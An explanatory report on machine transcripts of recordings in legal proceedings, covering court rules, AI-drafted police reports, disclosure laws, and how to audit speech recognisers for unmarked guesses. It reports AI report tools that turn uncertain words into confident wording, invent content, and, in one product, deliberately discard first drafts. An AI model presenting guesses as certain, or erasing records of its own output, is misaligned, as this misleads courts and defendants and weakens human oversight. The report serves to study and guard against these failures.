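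Few jurors would benefit from the full entry. Harrington notes that about one in six adults eligible for jury service in the UK has low literacy, and that a cluttered transcript can distract readers from its content. Under the compromise, the jury would see "14:32 Unidentified man: He put the [one word unclear] away", linked to the audio if the court decides to play it.

An entry like this takes far longer to prepare than a typed line, so it makes sense only for words that could affect a charge or a verdict. The transcriber may not know which words those are, and an investigator who has read "gun" with no sign of doubt may see no reason to ask. Keeping the audio, the first drafts and the software's alternatives for every recording would let a lawyer request a full entry once someone realises that a word matters.

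## How courts and legislatures treat machine transcripts and the reports drafted from them

US and Australian courts start from the principle that a recording is the evidence and a transcript is only an aid to following it. In US federal courts, Rule 1002 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally requires a party who wants to prove a recording's contents to produce the recording. The leading Australian case is *Butera v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1987), which concerned translated conversations. The High Court held that jurors may have a transcript to help them perceive and understand a tape, but "not as evidence of the conversation", as McMahon and Fraser explain.

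If everyone follows this principle, a wrong word in a transcript should do little harm. Australian procedure expects the defence to check the transcript and negotiate an agreed version with the prosecution. If they cannot agree, the judge listens to the recording. The judge also tells jurors to listen carefully and to rely on what they hear wherever it differs from the transcript. Judge Berg did much the same in *Smith* when he played the interview and heard a question.

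These safeguards depend on people being able to hear the words without the text. When the speech is indistinct, a juror primed by the transcript could follow the judge's instruction exactly and still accept the transcript's wording. McMahon and Fraser argue that the transcript then takes priority in practice, contrary to the legal principle. They cite *R v Murrell* (New South Wales, 2001), in which they say a demonstrably misleading transcript passed every safeguard and reached the jury.

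Courts leave the content of a recording to the jury because they regard understanding speech as common knowledge. McMahon and Fraser accept that this is true of everyday conversation, but argue that working out what was said on an indistinct recording requires scientific methods. They add that few jurors, lawyers or judges know what can distort their hearing of such a recording.

### Police officers as "ad hoc experts"

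Witnesses normally need training or experience in a field before they can give an expert opinion. Australian courts make an exception for investigators who transcribe indistinct recordings. An officer with no training in phonetics may count as an "ad hoc expert" on a recording's contents after playing it many times, and may prepare the transcript that the jury reads.

There are practical reasons for this. Expert transcription is slow, and few people can do it. An investigator may know the speakers' voices, nicknames and slang, which can help them recognize words a stranger would miss. Replaying a passage also helps at first, since listeners rarely notice everything in one hearing.

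But repeated listening adds nothing to the recording. In the earlier example, the sound favoured "gum" over "gun" by 1.2 to 1. Every playing is of the same sound, so the likelihood ratio is still 1.2 after ten playings. It would grow to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, only if the playings were ten independent pieces of evidence. The officer's confidence can still grow, and an officer who expects to hear "gun" may become more confident of the wrong word.

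McMahon and Fraser object mainly that investigators may have information the court will never admit, and that this information can prime them. Legal scholars Gary Edmond and Mehera San Roque had already criticised the whole idea of ad hoc expertise in 2009.

A judge in Victoria considered some of these concerns in 2021, before the retrial of Jason Roberts, whom a jury later acquitted. The defence argued that some covert recordings were too unclear for jurors to properly conclude that they contained the words the prosecution claimed. It also called two forensic linguists from the United Kingdom, who said that nobody with an interest in the content should produce the transcript. Justice Kaye gave "particularly limited weight" to the transcripts that detectives had amended, listened to the recordings himself and ruled on each disputed passage. This reduced the influence of the police versions,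 but the disputed wordings could have affected what Kaye heard too.

Australia's main linguistics organisations asked the judiciary for reform in 2017. After a meeting in late 2019, four judges acknowledged that the linguists' concerns were valid and recommended further investigation. By August 2023 a working group of the Supreme Court of Victoria was considering the matter. McMahon and Fraser want each state and territory to have an independent service that produces a reliable transcript before the trial process begins. They doubt that having each side call its own linguist would be enough.

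Speech recognition makes the ad hoc expert doctrine harder to defend. An officer who corrects a machine's draft while replaying the audio would seem to qualify, since the test is familiarity with the recording. But the officer would have read the software's wording before hearing much of the audio. If a court asked only how often the officer had listened, it would not learn that a word such as "gun" first came from the software.

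### Disputed wording in American and English courts

US federal appeals courts have long differed over how to handle disputed transcripts. In *United States v. Onori* (1976), the appeals court for several southern states allowed each side to give the jury its own version, without the trial judge first deciding which was accurate. In *United States v. Robinson* (1983), the appeals court that covers Michigan considered rival transcripts the least desirable option and preferred an agreed version. Without one, the transcriber should confirm that they listened to the tape and transcribed it accurately, and the judge should compare the transcript with the tape. If part of the tape is inaudible, the judge should have the unreliable part of the transcript removed.

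The approach in *Robinson* can lead to a marked gap in the transcript, which the experiments on priming support, while *Onori* leaves jurors to choose between suggested wordings. But a judge who follows *Robinson* reads the disputed words while deciding whether they are audible, so the wording can prime the judge too. Machine transcripts add another difficulty, because an officer who uploaded a file can say only which file it was and what text came back, whereas a typist can testify about how carefully they listened and where they had doubts.

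In England and Wales, how a court treats a transcript depends largely on whether the defence objects. Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows a judge to exclude prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings too unfair. But lawyers may read an agreed interview transcript aloud without anyone having asked whether the recording supports each word. The reasoning in *R v Luttrell*, which requires a special warning about kinds of evidence with known dangers, could support a warning about machine transcripts of unclear speech. However, a warning would not help jurors find mistakes if they never hear the audio.

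### How US federal courts test machine output

The main rules for machine output offered as evidence in its own right set very different standards from those for a transcript offered as an aid.

| Federal rule | What the party offering the output must do |
|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | Describe the process or system and show that it produces an accurate result |
| 902(13) | Supply a certificate from a qualified person in place of a live witness |
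| 702 | Show that an expert's opinion will help the court, has a sufficient factual basis and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied |

The first two rules concern authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party says it is. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept that claim. Rule 702, which contains the standard often called *Daubert* after a 1993 Supreme Court decision, requires the judge to find that an expert's opinion is more likely than not reliable.

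*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 and discusses the criticism that this rule confuses authentication with reliability. The difference matters for speech recognition. A witness might satisfy Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that the software gets 95% of words right and that the transcript came from the recording in the case. The court would still know little about whether the software could tell "gum" from "gun" under engine noise.

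Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI to reach an opinion. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the rule does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, or through a witness who only operated the software. He adds that the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements, probably does not help either, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software.

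### The text and status of proposed Rule 707

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The version it published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) reports that if such evidence would be subject to Rule 702 when given by a witness, a court could admit it only if it met Rule 702(a)–(d). Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example, an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

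Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet that needed a rule. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary or independent tests could be enough.

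In May 2026 the committee produced a revised draft, which covers artificial intelligence and has five parts:

- The party offering the evidence must establish that it will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case.
- The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court may rely on other proof.
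- The other side must receive reasonable notice.
- The rule does not apply to facts that a court may accept without proof.
- Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, judges should ask whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. They should also consider which records the system keeps, which it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A supplier whose system has excellent scores on audiobooks would have trouble meeting these tests for a covert recording of men with strong regional accents.

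Even so, a court could find a recogniser reliable on average and admit its transcript without any doubtful words marked. The defence's best argument for examining a particular word is the requirement of reliable application to the facts of the case. If the software scored "gun" at 0.53 and "gum" at 0.40, the defence could accept that the system generally works and still object to "gun". However, the draft does not require the system to have saved those scores.

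Rule 707 has no legal force. The committee voted 8–1 to publish the original version, with the Justice Department dissenting, but on 7 May 2026 it decided not to publish the revised draft for another round of comment because it wanted technology experts to examine the draft first. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider, among other things, whether the rule is necessary. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

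### Whether Rule 707 would cover a transcript used as an aid

The draft would probably not cover the most common use of a machine transcript, which is to help jurors follow a recording. It applies to evidence that a party offers, and a transcript used only in this way is not formally evidence. A prosecutor could therefore give the jury a recogniser's text as an aid without proving that the recogniser is reliable. The defence could still object that the text is inaccurate or unfair, but would have to find the errors.

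A judge might take a broader view when the speech is indistinct. According to the draft note, a party should not be able to evade Rule 702 by offering AI output without an expert. If jurors can make out the disputed words only after reading them, the transcript supplies the content of the evidence, whatever its formal status, so a court could reasonably treat it as equivalent to a phonetician's opinion. The draft does not settle this point, but the committee could by adding a sentence about transcripts to its note.

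Rule 707 would have a clearer role if the recording no longer existed. Rule 1004 generally allows other proof of a lost recording's contents, unless the party offering that proof lost or destroyed the recording in bad faith. A machine transcript offered on this basis would be evidence, but the judge would still have to decide whether transcription required expertise, since an ordinary witness may repeat a conversation they heard clearly. The case for applying Rule 707 would be much stronger if the speech was faint or overlapping.

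Rule 707 would not have decided *Smith* either. Berg was ruling on whether the jury could hear Smith's statements, and under Rule 104(a), federal judges deciding such preliminary questions are not bound by the rules of evidence, except those on privilege. Many decisions that depend on a transcript are made at this stage, before a trial where Rule 707 could apply.

### Machine transcripts of court hearings

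Appeal judges usually work from the written record of the trial and may never hear the audio. In *Williams v. State*, decided on 23 July 2026, the Indiana Court of Appeals had to work from a transcript that it called "far from the best".

The case concerned a man sentenced to 40 years in prison after selling drugs to someone who then died of an overdose. Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026) quotes at length a footnote listing errors in the transcript. Some typing mistakes changed the meaning of testimony, questions or objections. The transcript also misnamed witnesses and lawyers, and attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court and an objection to the bailiff. The court could say only that Williams had "presumably" made that objection.

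According to Simple Justice, the court did not think the errors were bad enough to prevent review. It said that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript and reminded people who use such tools to proofread the results. The court inferred the possible use of AI from the types of error, and its footnote does not identify any software. According to Language Log, the court reporter almost certainly used speech recognition for a first draft and failed to correct it.

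Reports differ on who wrote the decision. Language Log names Judge Jeffrey Marchal, but 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* names Judge Paul Felix. Felix is more likely, because the Indiana Supreme Court's *Indiana Appellate Transfer Action* (2026) lists him on Court of Appeals panels in other cases. The confusion may have arisen because Indiana appeal decisions also name the trial judge near the top.

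The judges noticed these mistakes because bailiffs do not object to evidence and courts do not argue for convictions. A transcript that changed "I did look" to "I didn't look" would still make sense, so an appeal judge would have no such clue. Simple Justice points out that a lawyer who takes over a case for the appeal was not at the trial and cannot tell which parts of the transcript are accurate. Proofreading the text without the audio would not solve this.

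A Virginia court dealt with the same risk by refusing to release an automatic transcript. The Fairfax County Circuit Court had begun to supply unchecked machine transcripts of its hearings to parties who needed them, for information only. In April 2026 an independent writer asked for the transcript of a child custody trial, *Fairfax v. Fairfax*. Judge Timothy McEvoy reviewed the transcript, found it "replete with errors, omissions, and other inaccuracies", and refused the request on 22 May. His order appears in Reason's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial* (2026).

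McEvoy thought that releasing the machine transcript could misrepresent the trial and harm the children. He saw no prejudice to either party, because a court reporter had attended and could produce a certified transcript. This alternative is available only when someone has made a better record, and a certified transcript would probably cost a member of the public at least hundreds of dollars. Under the court's rules, nobody may rely on one of its machine transcripts unless all the parties agree and the court makes a further order. This rule protects the official record, but a party who reads a machine transcript while preparing a case may still remember its wording.

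Litigants can also submit machine transcripts themselves. *Appeal tossed over AI-faked transcript* (Schmitz, 2026) reports that the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal threw out the appeal of a self-represented man who had used uncertified AI transcripts of his trial. The opposing lawyers found several inaccuracies because they had a reason to check the text and were prepared to spend the time.

### How Draft One turns a recording into a police report

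Some police departments now use AI to draft reports from body-camera footage, so an uncertain word can influence a case even if nobody offers the transcript in court. The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, a company that also dominates the market for police body cameras. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, and Resch, in *Generative Suspicion*, describe how it works:

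1. The officer's camera records an encounter, and speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. The officer selects the recording and enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest.
3. An LLM, GPT-4 in the version that Stanley describes, turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the style of a police report.
4. The draft contains bracketed gaps for details that the officer has to supply, such as names or a legal justification.
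5. The officer edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and submits it.

An uncertain word can become harder to recognise at the third step. Suppose a driver says something that could be "he put the gum away" or "he put the gun away", and the recogniser writes "gun". The LLM might then write, "The driver stated that the other man had put away a firearm." A reader of the transcript could notice that "gun" sounds like "gum", but "firearm" sounds like neither, so the report contains no clue to the mistake. Resch reports that such systems replace some words with "more objective" ones, so the report may not contain the words people used.

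An Axon executive told prosecutors that the company turns off "all the creativity" so the model sticks to the facts. This might make the model invent less, but the model has only the transcript to work from. If the transcript has a wrong word, even a faithful narrative will repeat the error.

The bracketed gaps do not solve this problem either, because they mark only the details the system lacks, not those it has guessed. Axon also offers a setting that inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check whether officers read the draft. Its chief executive said that most agencies did not want to use it. An officer who deletes the squirrel has read the text with some attention, but could still miss a guess such as "gun" that fits the story.

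Draft One worked less well in loud places and when other conversations or radio chatter interfered, according to customer reports that Stanley cites. The same conditions make speech ambiguous. In its guide, Axon tells officers to describe events aloud and repeat what suspects say, so that the microphone captures it. This may help when a suspect mumbles, but if the officer misheard the suspect, the recording will clearly contain the officer's mistaken version.

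In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, said they would not accept police reports written with AI. They had found one, written with Draft One, that wrongly placed an officer at a scene. Such an error is easier to disprove than a misheard remark because duty records show where officers were.

Marking words with low confidence scores might not have flagged the mistake in the Heber City draft, which said an officer had turned into a frog. The mistake came from a film's dialogue, which a speech recogniser could have transcribed correctly and with high scores. A person who played the footage would have understood at once that the voices came from a film.

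### What the system keeps

A defence lawyer needs the recording, the transcript, the first draft and the officer's changes to trace a phrase in a report back to the audio. When prosecutors asked whether Axon preserves the first draft, an executive replied that it does not, "and that's by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Resch, citing research by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, adds that Draft One did not keep complete records of the instructions to the LLM. These accounts describe the product in 2024 and 2025, and Axon may since have changed what it stores.

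Without the first draft, nobody can tell whether the officer remembered the word "firearm" or merely left it in. Stanley argues that the body-camera recording and the officer's memory should be separate sources of evidence. If a report only rewrites the recording, it adds no independent support, but a prosecutor who has both may think the officer's account confirms the transcript. Reading the draft may also change what the officer remembers.

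The Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to give the defence information in their possession that suggests the defendant may not be guilty. A record showing that the speech recogniser scored "gum" almost as high as "gun" could qualify if the case depended on a gun. But if the software discards its alternatives, prosecutors may have no such record to hand over. The defence could run the recording through a recogniser again, though a newer version might give different scores.

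Some departments could not identify which reports AI had helped to write. Officers had to acknowledge in Axon's system that they had used AI, but the acknowledgement did not have to appear in the final report. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had "no way to search for these on our end".

### The Arizona probable-cause ruling

When a report discloses that AI took part, a court at least knows it, but an Arizona case shows how little the court may be able to do with that fact. On 29 October 2026 a state trooper arrested a driver for driving under the influence, speeding and having an open container of alcohol. Court records show that the car was travelling at over 100 miles an hour. The trooper also reported that it had strayed from its lane and that the driver's breath smelled of alcohol.

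The trooper's statement of probable cause, the grounds for believing that the driver had committed a crime, ended with a disclosure that Truleo AI had assisted with the report and that the content reflected the trooper's own observations and recollections. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, reports that Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written all or part of the factual allegations. He found he could not determine probable cause and released the driver, who failed to appear for a court date on 12 November.

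Fenzel's decision concerned who had written the allegations, not whether a recogniser had transcribed speech incorrectly. The main facts did not depend on unclear speech. A microphone cannot record the smell of alcohol, so that observation must have come from the trooper or been invented. Because the disclosure did not separate the trooper's observations from the software's wording, it cast doubt on all of them equally.

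A commissioner who decides whether to hold someone usually has only the paperwork and cannot question the officer at length, so declining to rely on a report is defensible if its text does not show which facts the officer observed. One could still argue that the Fenzel ruling went too far, because the trooper had adopted the report as his own account and judges accept statements that other people help to draft. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a more specific disclosure might have led to a different result.

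### What California and Utah require officers to disclose

California and Utah both passed laws on AI-assisted police reports in 2025. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, is stricter. Utah's Senate Bill 180 requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI and sets two requirements for the reports.

| Subject | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the report | State that AI wrote it fully or in part, and name each AI program | State that it contains AI-generated content |
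| Officer's confirmation | Sign to verify having reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct | Certify having read and reviewed it for accuracy |
| First AI draft | Keep it for as long as the final report | No specific duty |
| Audit trail | Record who used the AI and which audio or video went into the report | No specific duty |
| Words the recogniser found uncertain | No specific duty | No specific duty |

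California also provides that an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement until it becomes the official report. An officer can therefore reject the machine's wording without appearing to have changed their story. The Policing Project at New York University has proposed a model law that would likewise preserve first drafts and audit trails. According to Resch, it would also require police to tell the prosecutor and the person under investigation that they had used AI.

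The notice in the report does not identify which words are doubtful. Its wording is the same whether the driver spoke clearly or a passing lorry drowned out half the answer, so a reader cannot use it to judge whether "gun" in particular is reliable. The officer's signature does not confirm the word either, because an officer influenced by the draft may certify a mistake in good faith.

Keeping the first draft helps more, because it shows what the officer changed. If both the draft and the final report contain "firearm", a lawyer knows that the word was there before the officer began to edit and may have come from the software. But the software writes the draft after the recogniser has chosen "gun" over "gum", so the draft doesn't show any doubt about that choice. A law meant to preserve that doubt would also have to cover the transcript, the rejected alternatives and any confidence scores.

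Officers could also use a machine transcript without triggering these duties. If an officer reads the transcript and then types a report unaided, probably no part of the report would count as AI-generated under either law. The report could still contain the recogniser's mistake in the officer's own words, with no notice.

For a lawyer who suspects such a mistake, the most useful part of California's law may be the duty to record which footage was used to draft the report. The lawyer can use that record to find the audio and give the passage to a transcriber who has seen neither the report nor the machine's text.

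## Auditing a transcription system for false certainty

False certainty occurs when a transcription system prints words with no mark of doubt even though the recording does not settle what was said. A lawyer can check one disputed passage by tracing a police report back to its footage, but measuring how often the software makes this error requires testing it on many recordings. A police force could run such an audit before buying a product, a court could order one, and a defence expert could run a small version for a single case.

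### Test material

The auditor needs some recordings whose words are known. People with accents common in the area can perform short scripts under casework conditions, for example with a microphone under a car seat or a body-worn camera four metres away. Each speaker wears a microphone at the neck so the auditor can check that they kept to the script. People articulate more clearly when they read, so some recordings should be of free conversation. The speakers can help to transcribe these from the clear recording on the same day.

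The scripts should include pairs of sentences that differ in one important word, such as "gum" and "gun" or "did" and "didn't", with each word spoken equally often. Suppose the software writes "gun" for 92 of 100 recordings of "gun" and for 85 of 100 recordings of "gum". Testing only the recordings of "gun" would give an accuracy of 92%. But the software is only 0.92 / 0.85 = 1.08 times as likely to write "gun" when the speaker says "gun" as when the speaker says "gum", so a "gun" in the transcript is almost worthless as evidence of which word was spoken. A defence expert could run this test for one disputed word in the same model of car, though another speaker's voice would never match the suspect's exactly.

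Recordings from past cases show faults that the writers of scripted tests did not anticipate. Several people should transcribe these recordings without seeing the machine's text, the case file or one another's versions. Harrington and colleagues made their reference transcripts by correcting a speech recogniser's output, and they warn that correcting is a different process from transcribing from scratch.

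The audit also needs clips with no recoverable speech. For room tone, engine noise and music, the right output is no words. In other clips, the auditor replaces a spoken word with a loud noise, and the right output is a marked gap. These clips should be part of longer conversations, because a recogniser uses the surrounding words to guess.

### Scoring passages when nobody knows the words

An ordinary reference transcript has one right answer at each point. Suppose five people transcribe a covert recording blind, and two write "gum", two write "gun" and one leaves a gap. If the auditor puts "gum" in the reference, software that prints "gum" is scored as correct and software that prints "gun" is scored as wrong, even though both printed a word that the recording may not settle. For such a passage, the auditor should ignore which word the software chose and score only whether it marked the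 word as uncertain.

To rule out carelessness, the transcribers should listen again, still blind, before the auditor classifies the passage as settled or unsettled. Some passages will remain hard to classify. The auditor should report how many and leave them out of the score.

Scripted pairs allow a stricter check. The auditor can add noise until listeners who must choose between "gum" and "gun" are right only half the time. The software might still detect a difference that listeners miss. If it picks the right word in 60 of 100 such clips, it probably is detecting one, because random guessing would do that well less than 3% of the time. If it gets about 50 right and marks none as doubtful, all 100 count as false certainty, including the correct ones.

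### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | What word error rate (WER) misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked guesses | Unintelligible passages where the software wrote plain words, divided by all unintelligible passages | Testers leave these passages out or score them against another guess |
| Silent omissions | Unmarked gaps per hour of speech, and total seconds lost | A lost answer costs no more than the same number of scattered words |
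| Meaning-changing errors | Number per 1,000 words, and how many of them read well | "Not" counts the same as "um" |
| Speaker errors | Correct words attributed to the wrong person, divided by all correct words | A threat attributed to the wrong man adds nothing to the score |
| Calibration | Confidence compared with accuracy, separately for each noise level, accent and speaker | Confidence scores play no part in it |

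In the York recordings of thirteen men, the rate of unmarked guesses was 57 out of 69, or 83%. The system silently skipped 12 passages in about 66 minutes of speech, or 11 an hour. Substitutions that changed the meaning but made sense and sounded similar came to roughly 16 per 1,000 words. WER does not show any of these rates separately. The eleven-second omission described earlier added less than half a percentage point to the overall WER, but in an interview an omission that long could have removed a suspect's whole explanation.

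Judging whether an error changes the meaning is subjective, so two people should do it independently. Simple agreement can flatter them. In the York study, 88.5% of substitutions changed the meaning. Two raters who each chose "changed" that often at random would agree on about 80% of errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agreed on 90% of errors, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5, or halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

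An overall speaker-error rate can hide errors that fall mostly on one person. If the software recognises 1,000 words correctly but attributes 60 of them to the wrong speaker, the rate is 6%. If all 60 came from a man who spoke only 150 of the words, the software has attributed 40% of his words to somebody else.

Calibration needs the same breakdown. A product's confidence scores may be accurate for clear southern speech but far too high for a Yorkshire speaker beside a road, and an average over both would look acceptable.

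The audit also has to report how many clear words the software marked as unclear, because software could avoid every unmarked guess by writing "[unclear]" throughout. The reliability score that Huang and colleagues propose combines both faults in one number, but people differ about the right balance. Individual judgements in their listening test matched the majority only 78% of the time. Reporting the two figures separately lets a court decide how many gaps it will accept to avoid a wrong word.

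The auditor should measure these faults in whatever text people will read, which may be a summary. PROBabLE Futures (2026), a project on AI in law enforcement, gives the example of an officer who takes over an investigation and asks a chatbot for the key details. The auditor can run a recording through the system in which one word could be "gum" or "gun", and check whether the chatbot's answer still indicates any doubt about the word.

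### How many passages an audit needs

The 83% from York is an estimate from 69 passages, and another 69 might have given a different figure. The Wilson formula gives a range for the true rate, where p is the observed share, n is the number of passages and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 57/69 and n = 69, the interval runs from about 72% to 90%. This assumes that the passages are independent, but they came from only thirteen men. If the recogniser guesses at one man's mumbling, it will probably guess at his next mumble too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing n by the design effect:

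D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of passages per speaker and ρ is how strongly passages from the same speaker resemble one another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In York, m was 69/13 = 5.3. The study does not report ρ. If ρ were 0.3, D would be 2.3, the 69 passages would give about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 66–92%.

More audio from the same thirteen men would barely help. With 100 passages from each, D would be 30.7, and the 1,300 passages would give only as much information as 42 independent ones. An auditor with a fixed budget should record more speakers for less time each.

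If the software writes nothing for any of 300 clips without speech, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 clips would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of clips gives the approximate upper limit, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clips. A single failure in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

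Software that puts invented words into only 1% of long silences can still make many errors. The police force whose typists produce about 4,000 interview records a year might have ten long silences in each interview, or 40,000 a year, and the software would put invented words into about 400 of them.

Breaking results down by group needs the most data. To check within three percentage points that words scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten, an auditor needs at least:

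1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² = 384 words

Three noise levels and four accents make twelve groups, which together need about 4,600 words with scores near 0.9. The audit actually needs more than that, because words from the same speaker are not independent. A small police force could not do this alone for every accent, and it should report the interval for each group so that nobody mistakes a lack of data for a good result.

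### Records that a later challenger needs

An audit describes the software's general behaviour. To challenge one word in one transcript, a defence expert also needs the records of how that transcript came about:

- **The original audio**, with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The system should also keep any converted copy it transcribed, since Whisper produced quite different words from WAV and MP3 versions of one rehearsal recording.
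- **The exact version and settings**, including filters for silence, the language setting, any prompt and any list of special words.
- **The raw output**, with the alternatives, their scores and the times of any audio the software skipped.
- **Every human edit**, with who made it, when, and whether they played the audio first.

Custom word lists deserve attention because they can bias software towards the words they contain, much as a suggestion can bias what a listener hears. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports that the Irish Courts Service might use "bespoke dictionaries" to help its software with accents and local expressions. Such a list could help the software recognise the name of a village. But if a police force added drug slang, the software might insert drug terms into transcripts of conversations about something else, and an expert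 without the list could not discover why.

These records take up little storage. Half an hour of uncompressed speech takes up about 58 megabytes at a common quality setting, and five alternatives for each of 5,000 words, with their scores, would add less than one megabyte. Axon decided not to keep Draft One's first drafts because of disclosure, and a police force can require in its contract that they be kept.

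### Checks after a software update

Audit results go out of date quickly. CrisperWhisper 2.0 came out before Harrington and colleagues published their analysis of the earlier version, and they stress that any evaluation applies only to the system and data tested. An online service may change without the customer doing anything.

The auditor should keep a fixed set of clips and run it on every new version before officers use it. Comparing the versions clip by clip reveals more than comparing their average failure rates. Suppose the old version fails on 30 of 300 clips, and the update fixes 4 of those but fails on 14 others, for a total of 40 failures. If the two failure rates, 10% and 13%, came from separate samples, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the update made no overall difference, each of the 18 clips whose result changed would be equally likely to go either way,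 and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time. This is a good reason to hold back the update until someone has listened to the 14 clips.

Testing with a fixed set of clips can't reveal changes in the kind of recordings received, such as when officers start to upload doorbell recordings. To catch these changes, a typist could transcribe random one-minute extracts each month from recordings the system is currently processing, without seeing the machine's text. If transcription takes up to ten times the length of the audio, a hundred extracts would take up to 17 hours. Waiting for complaints would take less work, but people rarely complain about errors that read naturally.

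A police force also has to decide beforehand what audit result would make it stop using a system. McClory-Tiarks (2026), in a paper for the probation inspectorate, supports a mandatory check before staff adopt an AI tool, then continuing review and withdrawal "where harms emerge". A similar rule for transcription might suspend a product if its rate of unmarked guesses rose above an agreed limit.

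### A safety case for each use

Whether a failure rate found in an audit is acceptable depends on how the transcript is used. A rate that is harmless when an officer wants to find a passage may be intolerable when a prosecutor quotes that passage. Researchers at the University of York have proposed requiring police forces to produce a safety case for each use of speech recognition.

A British defence standard defines a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular purpose in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after their own disasters. The regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how it will meet that goal, which suits technology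 that changes faster than detailed rules can.

BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and privacy. An integrated argument connects technical results to the people and procedures around the software, and a grounded one ties those results to specific hazards. For transcription, a grounded argument would start from a hazard such as "an officer charges someone because of a word that cannot be determined from the recording" and work back to the tests and controls that make it unlikely.

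Habli and colleagues divide the whole argument into four parts. The right-hand column applies them to the transcription of suspect interviews.

| Part of the BIG argument | Evidence a police force might supply |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Error rates by accent, and who bears the cost of finding the errors |
| Safety of the whole system | Tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors, and a rule that staff play the audio before quoting it |
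| The model built for one purpose | Unmarked guesses, omissions and calibration on recordings like those in use |
| The general-purpose model | Tests of whether a language model that writes summaries adds facts or removes doubts |

A police force that applied to use the software for a second purpose could reuse much of this evidence, but not the argument about the whole system. For example, it might first use the software to search interviews and later want to summarise covert recordings for prosecutors. The speech recogniser might be the same, but the audio would be worse, and the prosecutors might never listen to the recordings.

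Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can become a paper exercise, as a review found after an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. They also cite critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and accept that industries adopt them mainly because the idea seems sensible. An organisation that writes its own safety case has a strong incentive to conclude that its system passes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan call safety cases "defensible" arguments in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but an argument can only be shown to be defensible if someone challenges it. A defence expert with access to the test results would be well placed to challenge the safety case for a transcription system.

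### What public bodies have published

| System | Published result |
|---|---|
| Irish Courts Service, DAR AI Assistant | 585 word errors in more than 30,000 checked words, with a stated WER of 2.2% |
| Tribunal transcription, England and Wales | "Strong accuracy" |
| Hertfordshire police, AI witness statements | Less readable than officers' statements on average, with some hallucinations |
| Justice Transcribe, probation | Meetings counted and time saved |

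The Irish Courts Service gave the clearest figures. It tested its software on hearings from around the country and found that poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents, TheStory.ie reports. It reported 585 errors in 30,000 words and an error rate of 2.2%, but those counts give a rate of 1.95%. The Courts Service may have counted errors or words in two ways. Either rate is low and suits the planned use, which is to help judges and staff find passages and then check them against the audio. Neither rate measures how often the software guessed at speech that the checkers could not make out.

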